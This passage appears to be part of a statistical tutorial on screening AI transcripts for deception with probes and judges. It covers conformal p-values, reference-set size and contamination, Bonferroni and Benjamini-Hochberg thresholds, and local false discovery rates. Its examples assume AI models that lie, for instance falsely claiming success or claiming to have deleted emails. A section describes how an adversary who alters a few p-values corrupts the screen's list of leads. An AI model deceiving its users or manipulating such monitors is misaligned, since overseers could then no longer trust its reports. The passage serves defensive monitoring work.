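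In the example, an honest transcript has a one in ten chance of scoring highest of the ten, in which case its p-value is 0.1. The "1 +" in the formula counts the screened item itself. Without it, that p-value would be zero.

The detector must also score the reference items and the screened items in the same way. If a probe was trained on the reference transcripts as examples of honesty, it will tend to give them lower scores than it gives new honest transcripts, and the new ones will get p-values that are too small. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore use separate data for fitting the detector and for calibration, and leave the detector unchanged while it scores both the calibration items and the screened items. A poor detector still gives valid p-values, but few deceptive items will get small ones.

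### How large the reference set must be

No conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference transcripts. In the ten-item example, a transcript with a score of 30 would get 0.1, the same as one with a score of 3.2. With 999 reference transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Reaching the false positive rate of 0.017% from the invented screen of 100,000 requires nearly 6,000 reference transcripts.

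Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, worked out how many reference items the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs to find nearly as much as it would with a perfectly known null. Their rule of thumb is n ≈ m/(αk), where m is the number of screened items, α is the target false discovery rate and k is the expected number of true discoveries if the null were perfectly known. If an auditor screens 100,000 transcripts with a 10% target, and 30 deceptive ones stand out clearly enough to be found with a known null, the rule gives about 33,000 honest reference transcripts. If only one does, the rule gives a million. When deception is rare, an auditor therefore needs a larger reference set as well as a better detector. Some methods avoid this requirement by fitting a null to the screened scores, but they need assumptions about its shape.

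A large reference set also reduces the risk from an unlucky draw. The guarantee that p ≤ t has probability at most t is an average over all the reference sets an auditor might draw, but a real auditor draws one and uses it thousands of times. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an unlucky set can make all later p-values too small. With 999 reference transcripts and a cut-off of p ≤ 0.01, the true false positive rate averages 1%, but for a particular set it can easily lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The 99,800 honest transcripts in the invented screen would then produce between about 480 and 1,700 false leads. Bates and colleagues also derive larger, corrected p-values that are valid for the particular set drawn with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, but these lower recall. Sharing a reference set also makes the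 p-values in a screen depend on one another.

### Undetected deception in the reference set

An auditor can rarely be sure that every reference transcript is honest. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied the effect of such errors on outlier detection in general. Suppose the reference set contains g honest items and h hidden deceptive ones. In the terms of a deception screen, they proved that if the auditor flags items with p ≤ α, the

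false positive rate ≤ α − [h/(g + 1)] × [share of hidden items above the threshold − α]

where the share is an average over reference sets. If hidden deceptive items exceed the threshold more often than a fraction α of the time, as they will with any reasonable detector, the screen flags fewer honest items than the auditor allowed for. The hidden items occupy the top ranks and push up the p-values of everything else, including real deception.

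The loss of recall is greatest at strict thresholds. Suppose the auditor in the invented example picks 10,000 transcripts at random as the reference set without checking any, so that about 20 are deceptive. At p ≤ 0.01, recall falls only from 75% to 73%. At p ≤ 0.001, the false positive rate drops to about 0.03% and recall falls from 46% to 34%. To get the smallest possible p-value, a deceptive transcript has to outscore all 20 deceptive transcripts in the reference set, and by exchangeability the chance of that is at most 1 in 21.

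However, contamination can make the test too lax if fewer than a fraction α of the hidden deceptive items exceed the threshold. This could happen with deception, since one of the probes in the previous section flagged only 2% of a model's unprompted deceptive answers. But the harm is small. By the same formula, the false positive rate rises by at most a factor of 1 + h/(g + 1), even if none of the hidden items exceeds the threshold. If 5% of the reference set is deceptive, a nominal 1% rate becomes at most about 1.05%.

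Deleting the highest scores to clean the reference set would also remove some honest items, making new honest items of the same kind look more extreme than they are. Bashari and colleagues instead have people label the highest-scoring reference items and delete only those that turn out to be outliers. They tested this with 50 labels on six image datasets, none related to deception. The table shows averages for a target false positive rate of 1%, with 1%, 3% and 5% of the reference set contaminated.

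| Treatment of the reference set | False positive rate | Recall relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Delete the top scores unseen | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Label the top 50, delete only outliers | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| Delete every outlier (not possible in practice) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

Deleting the top scores without checking the items flags up to 3.6 times as many honest items as it should, which is the only reason its recall seems best. Using the 50 labels to build a small clean set from randomly chosen items worked worst. The smallest possible p-value was at least 1/51, or almost 2%, so this method could never flag anything at the 1% level.

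People who label the top-scoring outputs for deception need tool logs or other outside evidence, because a successful lie looks honest in the text. If the null includes fiction and sincere mistakes, they should also keep the high-scoring examples of both. Deleting these because they look suspicious would repeat the error in the second row.

### When the screened traffic differs from the reference set

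A mismatch between the reference set and the traffic is more dangerous than a few hidden lies, because it can make p-values much too small. Suppose that honest transcripts in the invented screen scored half a standard deviation higher than the honest reference transcripts, perhaps because the reference set came from an earlier model or from simpler tasks. A cut-off of p ≤ 0.01 would then flag 3.4% of honest transcripts instead of 1%, and a cut-off of p ≤ 0.001 would flag nearly 0.5% instead of 0.1%. The stricter the cut-off, the larger the relative error.

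Weighting can correct one kind of mismatch, called covariate shift, in which the mix of items changes but honest items of any given kind still score as they did before. Each reference item gets a weight w equal to how common its kind is in the screened traffic divided by how common it is in the reference set. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, replace the counts in the p-value with sums of these weights. Leaving out their random treatment of ties, which makes the result slightly more cautious, the formula is

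p = (own weight + weights of reference items scoring at least as high) / (own weight + all reference weights)

Suppose the reference set contains 900 ordinary chats and 100 role-play transcripts, but half of the honest traffic being screened is role-play. Each ordinary chat then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each role-play transcript gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. One ordinary chat and 19 role-play transcripts in the reference set score at least as high as a screened role-play transcript. Its unweighted p-value is 21/1,001, or about 0.02, and its weighted p-value is (5 + 0.56 + 95)/(5 + 1,000), or about 0.10. About a tenth of the honest traffic scores that high, so the unweighted p-value makes the transcript look more suspicious than it should.

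Weighting raises the smallest p-value that a role-play transcript can get in this example from about 0.001 to 0.005. The method also needs overlap, as Hennhöfer and colleagues stress, because no weight can make up for a kind of transcript that the reference set lacks. If a kind is merely rare there, a few transcripts with huge weights determine every p-value. The auditor usually has to estimate the weights, and the exact guarantee then no longer holds. Weighting does not help if honest transcripts of the same kind score differently than before, as they might after a model update. In that case, the auditor needs a new reference set.

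Where the kinds are easy to tell apart, an auditor can instead compare role-play only with role-play. In the example, the p-value is then 20/101, or about 0.20. This method needs no weights, but each kind needs a reference set large enough to give p-values as small as the auditor wants.

Weighted p-values can also let the false discovery rate exceed its target when an auditor tests many items at once. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the rate at or below its target with ordinary conformal p-values. Jin and Candès found that this proof fails with weights, but the procedure met its target in all their experiments, and they left open whether it always does. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, November 2026) settled the question by constructing counterexamples. In one, with 80 reference items, eight test items and a target of 10%, the false discovery rate is about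 11.4%.

That example needs extreme weights, with the largest 137 times the smallest. Lim proved that the relative excess over the target is at most of the order of √(Bm/(nq)). Here B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, m is the number of test items, n is the number of reference items and q is the target. This bound is very cautious. In a wide numerical search, the excess stayed below 0.17 times that square root as long as B was at most a tenth of n, and the false discovery rate never exceeded 1.52 times its target. With the weights of the role-play example (B = 9), 100,000 reference transcripts, 1,000 screened ones and a 10% target, this rule of thumb puts the false discovery rate at no more than about 11.6%. With 100,000 screened transcripts, it gives no useful limit. Jin and Candès's own procedure, weighted conformalized selection, keeps the false discovery rate within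 the target if the weights are known, and is the safer choice in a large screen.

### Nulls for behaviours and features

The null hypothesis for a claimed behaviour is that its rate is at or below a set limit, because a single case would refute a null of "never". In the earlier example, the null was that the model claims success in at most 1% of runs where a quota runs out. If the model does so in five of 100 independent runs, we can calculate the p-value without a reference set. It is the probability of five or more such runs if the true rate is exactly 1%, which is about 0.003 by the binomial distribution.

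If a judge counts the deceptive runs, its errors on honest runs still affect the p-value. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, a model that deceives in 1% of runs could be flagged in about 2% of them. The probability of five or more flags in 100 runs would then be about 0.05. An auditor who ignored the judge's errors would report a p-value about fifteen times too small. The auditor can either have people check the flagged runs or include the judge's error rate in the null.

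For a neuron or SAE feature, the simplest null is that its activation has no association with the label "lie" or "honest", and shuffling the labels gives a p-value. Suppose an auditor has 50 lies and 50 honest denials, and measures the difference in a feature's average activation between them. The auditor then shuffles the labels at random 9,999 times and recomputes the difference each time. If 12 of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, p = (1 + 12)/(1 + 9,999) = 0.0013. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same exchangeability argument to prove that this p-value is valid. The smallest possible p-value here depends on the number of shuffles, so the auditor can lower it by running more, until every possible relabelling has been used.

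The shuffle has to account for how the data were generated. If all the lies came from one prompt and all the honest denials from another, a feature that responds to the wording of the first prompt will get a tiny p-value even if it has nothing to do with lying. Shuffling helps only if each prompt has both lies and honest denials, so that the auditor can shuffle within prompts.

### Assuming an output is untrustworthy until shown otherwise

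All of these nulls presume innocence. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, reverse the burden of proof. Their null is that an output fails some standard, and a small p-value is evidence that it meets the standard. In their main example, a model writes reports on X-ray scans, and the standard is agreement with a human expert's report. They train a predictor of agreement on some scans that have expert reports and use the others as a reference set. For a new report, they compute

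p = (1 + number of failing reference reports with a predicted agreement at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n counts all the reference reports, failing or not. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then selects the reports to hand to doctors, and the false discovery rate is the average share of those that fail the standard. The study concerns factual quality, not deception, but an auditor could use the same method to certify transcripts as honest.

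The choice of null depends on what happens to an item after the test selects it. If people will investigate the item, or if someone may accuse the model of lying, the auditor should presume honesty to limit false leads. If people will act on the output without further checks, the auditor should presume that it is untrustworthy, since the error to limit is trusting a deceptive output. Many transcripts may end up neither flagged nor certified.

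When deception is rare, the reversed test needs a far stricter target. In the invented screen, certifying all 100,000 transcripts would give a false discovery proportion of only 0.2%, so even a useless detector would meet a target of 1%. With a target of 0.01%, the auditor could certify the roughly 90,100 transcripts that score below about 1.3, of which about nine would be deceptive. People would review the other 9,900 or so.

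The two directions also need different data. Flagging deception requires a reference set of honest transcripts, which are plentiful, while certifying honesty requires deceptive transcripts that are exchangeable with those in the traffic. Most available examples of deception are provoked lies, which detectors catch more easily than unprompted ones. A reference set of provoked lies would make unprompted deception look honest, so the test would certify too much of it.

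## Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds for large batches of transcripts

A cut-off of p ≤ 0.01 produced 998 false leads in the hypothetical screen of 100,000 transcripts, so a large batch needs a stricter cut-off. Bonferroni's rule sets one that limits the family-wise error rate, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets one that limits the false discovery rate. Both come from general statistics rather than work on deception.

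### Bonferroni and Holm

To keep the family-wise error rate at or below α in a screen of m transcripts, Bonferroni's rule flags a transcript only if

p ≤ α/m

The proof takes one line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality), so if m₀ of the transcripts are honest,

P(at least one false lead) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

Nothing in this argument requires the transcripts to be independent.

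*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a less strict rule than Bonferroni's with the same guarantee. The auditor sorts the p-values of the m transcripts and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, flagging transcripts until a p-value exceeds its limit. If m₀ of the transcripts are honest, Boole's inequality implies that all their p-values exceed α/m₀ with probability at least 1 − α. In that case the procedure never flags an honest transcript. If it reaches the first honest one, it has flagged at most the m − m₀ deceptive transcripts, so the limit is at most α/m₀ and the procedure stops there.

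Holm's method flags everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. In one of Holm's examples, four of ten hypotheses are true, four are wildly false and two are moderately false. At a 5% level, the probability of detecting both moderately false hypotheses is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's method. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, called Holm's method "uniformly better" and suggested that public health researchers had neglected it because textbooks presented it as a series of rejections rather than an adjustment to p-values. The gain is negligible in a screen for rare deception, though. Even after Holm's method had flagged all 200 deceptive transcripts in the invented screen, its limit would be only 0.2% higher than Bonferroni's.

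### Benjamini-Hochberg on ten p-values

For a target false discovery rate q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest a limit of q × i/m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that transcript and every transcript with a smaller p-value.

The table applies all three methods to ten invented p-values, with α and q both set to 10%.

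| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0111 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.0143 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.0250 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.0333 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.09 |
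| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.1000 | 0.10 |

Bonferroni flags one transcript, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg five. The third-ranked transcript has a p-value of 0.034, above its Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 0.03, but the procedure still flags it because the fifth-ranked transcript meets its limit.

This makes sense when we consider the cut-off instead of the individual transcript. If all ten transcripts were honest, a cut-off of 0.034 would produce 0.34 false leads on average. It yields three leads, so the estimated false share is 0.34/3, or 11%, which is over the target. A cut-off of 0.047 would produce 0.47 false leads on average but yields five leads, so the estimated false share is 0.47/5, or 9.4%. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure always picks the cut-off t that yields the most leads, among those for which m × t divided by the number of leads is at most q.

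Benjamini and Hochberg's worked example used a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial compared 15 outcomes and reported lower mortality for one treatment, with a p-value of 0.0095. At a 5% level, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Three outcomes meet it, but mortality does not. Mortality had the fourth smallest p-value, so its Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off is 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013, which it meets.

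### Why the procedure controls the false discovery rate

The estimate above isn't yet a proof, because it treats the cut-off as fixed when the auditor chooses it after seeing the p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee by induction on the number of tests. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) traces a shorter argument to a 2001 paper by Benjamini and Yekutieli.

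Let p be the p-value of one honest transcript, R the number of leads the procedure returns, and R* the number it would return if p were zero. If the procedure flags the transcript, lowering p further doesn't change the number of leads, so R = R*. The procedure flags the transcript exactly when p ≤ qR*/m, so the transcript adds 1/R* to the false discovery proportion in that case and 0 otherwise.

R* depends only on the other transcripts' p-values. If p is independent of those, then whatever R* turns out to be, the probability that p ≤ qR*/m is at most qR*/m. The transcript's average contribution is at most

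(1/R*) × (qR*/m) = q/m

Adding up the contributions of all m₀ honest transcripts gives

false discovery rate ≤ q × m₀/m

The proof holds however the deceptive transcripts score and however those scores depend on one another. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives the full details, along with proofs for some kinds of dependence among honest transcripts.

The factor m₀/m, the share of transcripts that are honest, makes the procedure slightly stricter than it needs to be. In the hypothetical screen, a 10% target gives a false discovery rate of 9.98%. If a quarter of the transcripts were deceptive, the rate would be 7.5%, and the auditor could use a looser cut-off and still meet the target. Storey's correction estimates the share of honest transcripts from the data and adjusts for it, and Bates and colleagues proved that it remains valid with p-values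 computed from a shared reference set. When deception is rare, the correction makes almost no difference.

### Results for the invented screen

With 100,000 transcripts, Bonferroni at 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.0000005, which corresponds to a score of 4.89. The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off depends on the data, so the table gives the value it would typically be near, along with the expected numbers of leads.

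| Rule | Score cut-off | Leads | True | False | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.01, no correction | 2.33 | 1,148 | 150 | 998 | 75% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 50% | 3.12 | 181 | 90 | 90 | 45% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 3.96 | 37 | 34 | 3.7 | 17% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 4.89 | 6 | 6 | 0.05 | 3% |

Bonferroni flags about six of the 200 deceptive transcripts. Benjamini-Hochberg at a 10% false discovery rate flags nearly six times as many, along with about four false positives. Its recall is still only 17%, even though the detector's AUROC is 0.98.

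The two methods also respond differently to the data. If 2,000 of the 100,000 transcripts were deceptive instead of 200, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off at 10% would automatically fall to about 3.08, and recall would rise to 47%. Bonferroni's cut-off would stay at 4.89 and its recall at 3%. If the auditor instead screened a million transcripts with the original base rate, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off would stay near 3.96, but Bonferroni's would rise to 5.33, where recall is about 1%. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, which used at most 64 tests, their procedure's advantage also grew with the number of false null hypotheses and, in most settings, with the number of tests.

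The 10% is an average across screens. With about 37 leads, one screen could easily contain one false lead and another seven, so the false share in a particular screen could range from about 3% to 19%.

### What counts as the batch

Both methods depend on m, the number of transcripts tested, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the auditor first keeps the 1,148 transcripts with p ≤ 0.01 and then runs Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% on only those, with m = 1,148. The limit for the largest p-value is then 0.10, which every p-value is below, so the procedure flags all 1,148. Of these, 87% are false discoveries, the same share as with no correction. Because the p-values were already used to select these transcripts, m must count all 100,000.

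An auditor can validly narrow the batch by a criterion other than the score. For example, they can screen only runs in which a tool call failed, as long as m is the number of those runs and the reference set also consists only of runs with a failed tool call.

Splitting a batch can push the share of false leads above the chosen rate. Suppose the auditor screens the same 100,000 transcripts in 100 daily batches of 1,000, each with two deceptive transcripts, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% each day. Each day's false discovery rate is below 10%, but that rate is an average in which the many days without leads count as zero. Over the 100 days, the auditor would collect about 73 leads, of which about 20, or 27%, would be false. If reviewers work through one combined pile of leads, the auditor should run the procedure on the combined batch.

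### How many reference transcripts each cut-off needs

Because n reference transcripts can't give a p-value below 1/(n + 1), each cut-off in the invented screen sets a minimum size for the reference set:

| Rule | p-value cut-off | Honest reference transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 50% | 0.0009 | 1,100 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 0.000037 | 27,000 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.0000005 | 2,000,000 |

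The middle figure is a bare minimum, close to the 29,000 or so that Mary and Roquain's rule of thumb gives for 34 detectable transcripts. With 27,000 reference transcripts, a transcript can become a lead only if it outscores nearly all of them, so a single unusually high honest score in the reference set can leave the auditor with no leads. By a rough calculation, the screen would return leads in only about four runs out of ten, compared with about nine out of ten with 100,000 reference transcripts.

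Mary and Roquain proved that when the reference set is too small relative to the batch, no method that uses only the scores and the reference set can both control the false discovery rate and find nearly as much as Benjamini-Hochberg would if the null distribution were known. In their application to detecting faint galaxies, they had about 3.3 million reference values for a similar number of tests.

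The two million reference transcripts required by Bonferroni are close to what an exact calculation gives. Suppose the auditor flags only transcripts that outscore every reference transcript. If all n reference transcripts and all m screened ones are honest, the highest score is equally likely to belong to any of them, so the probability of a false lead is m/(n + m). To bring this down to 5% for 100,000 screened transcripts, n has to be 1.9 million. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that, for conformal methods in general, controlling the family-wise error rate with a large reference set takes almost the full Bonferroni correction.

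An auditor can't reach these numbers by filling the reference set with transcripts drawn at random from the traffic and not checked for deception. Deception would then be as common in the reference set as in the batch, so the two would be statistically indistinguishable, and Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% would return no leads in at least 90% of runs.

### Accusations, sanctions and leads

Bonferroni suits a public accusation, which should rest on discoveries one can "safely" claim, as Holm put it. It also suits an automatic sanction, such as a script that suspends an agent's access as soon as the detector flags it, because nobody will catch a mistake before it does harm. For an automatic sanction, the auditor has to count every test the script will ever run, because a script that applies Bonferroni at 5% to each day's batch of 100,000 honest transcripts will wrongly suspend an agent about once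 every 20 days.

Benjamini-Hochberg suits leads that people will check against tool logs or other evidence, but its list isn't fit for publication before that check. In the invented screen with a 10% target, the probability that at least one of the 37 leads is false is about 98%. The 10% target also doesn't apply to a subset that the auditor picks afterwards, such as the five leads that would look worst if published.

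Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes methods that fall between Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg. Some limit the probability that the share of false leads exceeds a chosen value, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average share but a weaker one than Bonferroni's. Others give a lower bound on the number of true leads in every possible subset. With high probability all of these bounds hold together, so the auditor can look at the results before choosing which leads to emphasise.

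For most screens, it makes sense to use Benjamini-Hochberg to choose which transcripts people read, and to base any accusation on what they find. If the logs show that an agent deleted no emails, its claim to have deleted them is false, no matter how many transcripts the auditor searched to find it. The case for Bonferroni is strongest when a claim can't be checked this way, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden goal.

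### Several detectors on one transcript

An auditor may run several detectors on each transcript, say two probes and two judges. If each flags 1% of honest transcripts and the auditor follows up on any flag, the false positive rate could be as high as 4%. Running Benjamini-Hochberg separately for each detector doesn't guarantee that the merged list meets the target false discovery rate. In the worst case, four detectors find the same 34 deceptive transcripts but different false leads. If the merged list contains 34 true leads and 15 false ones, about 31% of it is false, even though each detector's list met its 10% target.

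In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combined four scores to detect hallucinations (confident but wrong answers) rather than deception. They sampled 20 answers to each question, and each score measured disagreement among the answers in a different way. They converted each score to a conformal p-value by comparing it with the scores of 1,000 questions that a model usually answered correctly. They then applied a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg to each question's four p-values.

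For a 10% false alarm rate, and ignoring a small safety margin, the rule flags a question if its smallest p-value is at most 0.012, its two smallest are at most 0.024, its three smallest are at most 0.036, or all four are at most 0.048. A question can therefore be flagged for one very suspicious score or for four moderately suspicious ones. These limits are about half the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg limits because four scores of the same answers are far from independent.

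On two question-answering datasets and four open models, the combination caught between 57% and 91% of the questions that led to hallucinations, at a 10% false alarm rate. It was the best method in three of the eight cases and never fell more than about 4.5 percentage points behind the best single score. No single score was as dependable, and one caught 73% in one case but only 30% in another. The benefit of combining scores is therefore mostly that it avoids relying on the wrong one. Li and colleagues tuned the limits to give the 10% rate, and they acknowledge that 1,000 reference questions are too few for their theoretical guarantee.

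Although the method borrows from Benjamini-Hochberg, it doesn't control the false discovery rate across questions. Its 10% is the probability of flagging any one question that is fine, which would produce 9,980 false positives in the hypothetical screen.

To control the false discovery rate across the whole batch with Benjamini-Hochberg, the auditor needs one p-value per transcript. This can be the lowest false alarm rate at which Li and colleagues' rule would still flag the transcript. If four detectors give p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.6, the combined p-value is 0.033, about eight times the smallest of the four. Combining the p-values also raises the smallest p-value that the reference set can produce, so the 10% screen would need between 56,000 and 222,000 reference transcripts instead of 27,000, depending on how many detectors agree.

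Combining the scores first is usually better. The auditor might average the four detectors' scores, or train a classifier on them using separate data, and then compute a single conformal p-value from the combined score. If the reference transcripts go through the same steps, this p-value is valid however strongly the detectors are correlated, and it needs no correction for the use of four detectors.

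### When a few p-values change

Bonferroni compares each transcript's p-value with a fixed cut-off, but under Benjamini-Hochberg each additional flagged transcript loosens the cut-off for all the others. A few wrong p-values can therefore cause errors on other transcripts too. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) studied an adversary who can alter a small number of p-values before the procedure runs. They assumed that the adversary sees all the p-values and knows the target false discovery rate and which items are honest, though they argue that the adversary would do nearly as well without knowing which items are honest if most of them are.

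In the simulations, 900 of the 1,000 items were null and the target false discovery rate was 10%. The table shows the average false discovery proportion after the changes. The columns give the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores of the true signals and the null items.

| p-values changed | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
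| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

A planted item does the most damage when the detector barely separates true signals from null items, because the procedure then usually flags nothing else, so the planted item is the whole list. A few false entries hardly matter when the signals are strong and numerous. Stricter targets make the procedure more vulnerable because they also shorten the list.

Chen and colleagues also ran tests on real credit card transactions, using conformal p-values for batches of 900 genuine payments and 100 frauds. With no p-values changed, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% flagged about 56 transactions, of which 9% were genuine. Changing ten p-values raised that share to 23%, and changing 20 raised it to 31%.

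Deception screens resemble the vulnerable cases, because deception is rare and detectors are weak on unprompted deception. If 20 honest transcripts in the invented screen got p-values near zero, the cut-off at a 10% target would fall from 3.96 to about 3.81. The list would grow to about 68 leads, and 27 of them, or 39%, would be false. A batch of corrupted files or an unfamiliar language could cause this without an adversary, if the detector gives such transcripts extreme scores. Reviewers would notice a cluster of similar false leads at the top of the list, and the auditor could then fix the cause and run the procedure again. A script that acts on the list automatically lacks this safeguard, which is another reason to give it a fixed cut-off such as Bonferroni's.

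## Local false discovery rates and nulls estimated from the data

In the invented screen, Benjamini-Hochberg at a 10% target gives the auditor about 37 leads, of which about four are false. The 10% is an average over the whole list. A transcript that scores 5 is much less likely to be honest than one that barely passes the cut-off of 3.96, and a reviewer about to open a transcript would want the probability that this particular one is honest. Statisticians call this probability the local false discovery rate, or local fdr. They developed it mainly for genetics, and the evidence on how well it works comes from genetic data and simulations, not from work on deception.

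### The two-groups model

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, assumes that each item in a large batch is either null or non-null. Null items make up a share 1 − π of the batch, where π is again the base rate. Their scores have a density f₀, a curve that gives how common each score is among them. Non-null items have a density f₁. The auditor sees only the mixture of the two:

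f(z) = (1 − π)f₀(z) + πf₁(z)

The local fdr is the share of the mixture at score z that comes from null items:

local fdr(z) = (1 − π)f₀(z) / f(z)

In the invented screen, f₀ is a normal curve centred on 0 and f₁ is the same curve centred on 3. A score of z is therefore e^(3z − 4.5) times as common among deceptive transcripts as among honest ones. Since there are 499 honest transcripts for every deceptive one,

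local fdr(z) = 499 / (499 + e^(3z − 4.5))

At the cut-off of 3.96 the exponential is about 1,600, so the local fdr is 499/2,100, or 24%. The table compares this marginal figure with the average for three of the earlier cut-offs.

| Rule | Score cut-off | False share of all leads | Chance that the last lead is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 3.96 | 10% | 24% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 50% | 3.12 | 50% | 79% |
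| p ≤ 0.01, no correction | 2.33 | 87% | 98% |

The false share of all leads is the average local fdr above the cut-off, so it is lower than the local fdr at the cut-off whenever higher scores are more reliable. An auditor who loosens the target from 10% to 50% gains more than 140 leads, about 60% of them false. The local fdr is one half at a score of about 3.57. Transcripts below that score are more likely to be honest than deceptive, and they include 143 of the 200 deceptive transcripts.

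The same gap appears in real data. Efron (2007), in *Size, Power and False Discovery Rates*, analysed the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. Among the 25 genes with scores of −3.39 or lower, an estimated 10.5% were false discoveries, but the local fdr ranged from 20% at the boundary to 1% at a score of −4.4. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, found a wider gap in some settings when they reran Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations. With the false discovery rate held at 5%, the last discovery in those settings was false more than 30% of the time.

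Soloff and colleagues also devised a procedure that limits the chance that the last lead, the flagged item with the largest p-value, is false. It doesn't require the auditor to estimate any densities. It subtracts ℓ × k/m from the k-th smallest of m p-values, where ℓ is the chosen limit, and flags everything up to the rank where the difference is smallest. Applied to the ten invented p-values from the Benjamini-Hochberg example, it flags two transcripts at ℓ = 10% and five at ℓ = 20%. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed for null items, the chance that the last lead is false is exactly ℓ times the null share. Conformal p-values that share a reference set are not fully independent. The limit for the last lead should normally be looser than the target for the whole list, because a reviewer who accepts 10% false leads on average must be willing to open a lead that has perhaps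 a 20% or 30% chance of being false.

Efron reports items with a local fdr of 20% or less. *E-values*, a 2019 paper on a related measure of evidence, gives the equivalent condition that the score must be at least 4(1 − π)/π times as common among non-null items as among null ones, where π is the proportion of non-null items. Efron assumes that π is at most 10%, and at 10% the required ratio is 36. In the invented screen, a transcript with a ratio of 36 would still be 93% likely to be honest. To meet the 20% limit there, the ratio has to reach 1,996, which it does at a score of 4.03.

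The probability also changes if the auditor knows something about the transcript besides its score. Suppose that 2% of runs with a failed tool call are deceptive, ten times the overall base rate, and that the detector works equally well on them. A run with a failed tool call that scores 3.57 then has a 9% chance of being honest, instead of 50%.

### How to estimate each part

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the mixture density, the null share and the null density. The density of deceptive scores doesn't appear in the final formula, so the auditor doesn't need examples of deception.

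The mixture density is the easiest part to estimate, because every screened item provides data about it. In the prostate study, 17 genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3, where Efron expected 2.68 null genes, so the local fdr in that bin is about 2.68/17, or 16%. The count in a single bin is noisy, so he fitted a smooth curve through the counts in all the bins, which raised the estimate to 24%. Rice and Spiegelhalter (2008), in *Comment*, fitted a curve for the local fdr itself and got similar results on four of his datasets.

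For the null share, the usual method is Storey's estimate, which uses large p-values. Honest transcripts have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while deceptive ones rarely have large p-values. The auditor picks a value λ, often 0.5, and computes

estimated null share = (number of p-values above λ) / [(1 − λ)m]

In the invented screen, about 49,900 of the 100,000 p-values exceed 0.5, so Storey's estimate of the null share is 49,900/50,000, or 99.8%. This happens to match the true share, but chance alone moves the estimate by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the 0.2% base rate of deception. The auditor therefore can't use it to measure how common deception is when deception is rare. The local fdr barely changes, because it makes almost no difference whether the formula uses 99.5% or 100%. The estimate is more informative when deception is common. If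 a quarter of the transcripts were deceptive, it would be about 75%. With a correct null, the method tends to overstate the null share because it counts deceptive transcripts with large p-values as honest.

The null density matters most, because it determines how many honest transcripts the auditor expects at each score. One option is to take it from outside the batch. Geneticists have a theoretical null, the standard normal distribution that their test statistics should follow if a gene has no effect. No theory gives the distribution of a detector's scores on honest transcripts, so the closest equivalent is a reference set of honest transcripts. The auditor can convert each p-value into the normal score with the same tail probability. If the reference set matches the traffic, the normal scores of honest transcripts follow a standard normal distribution.

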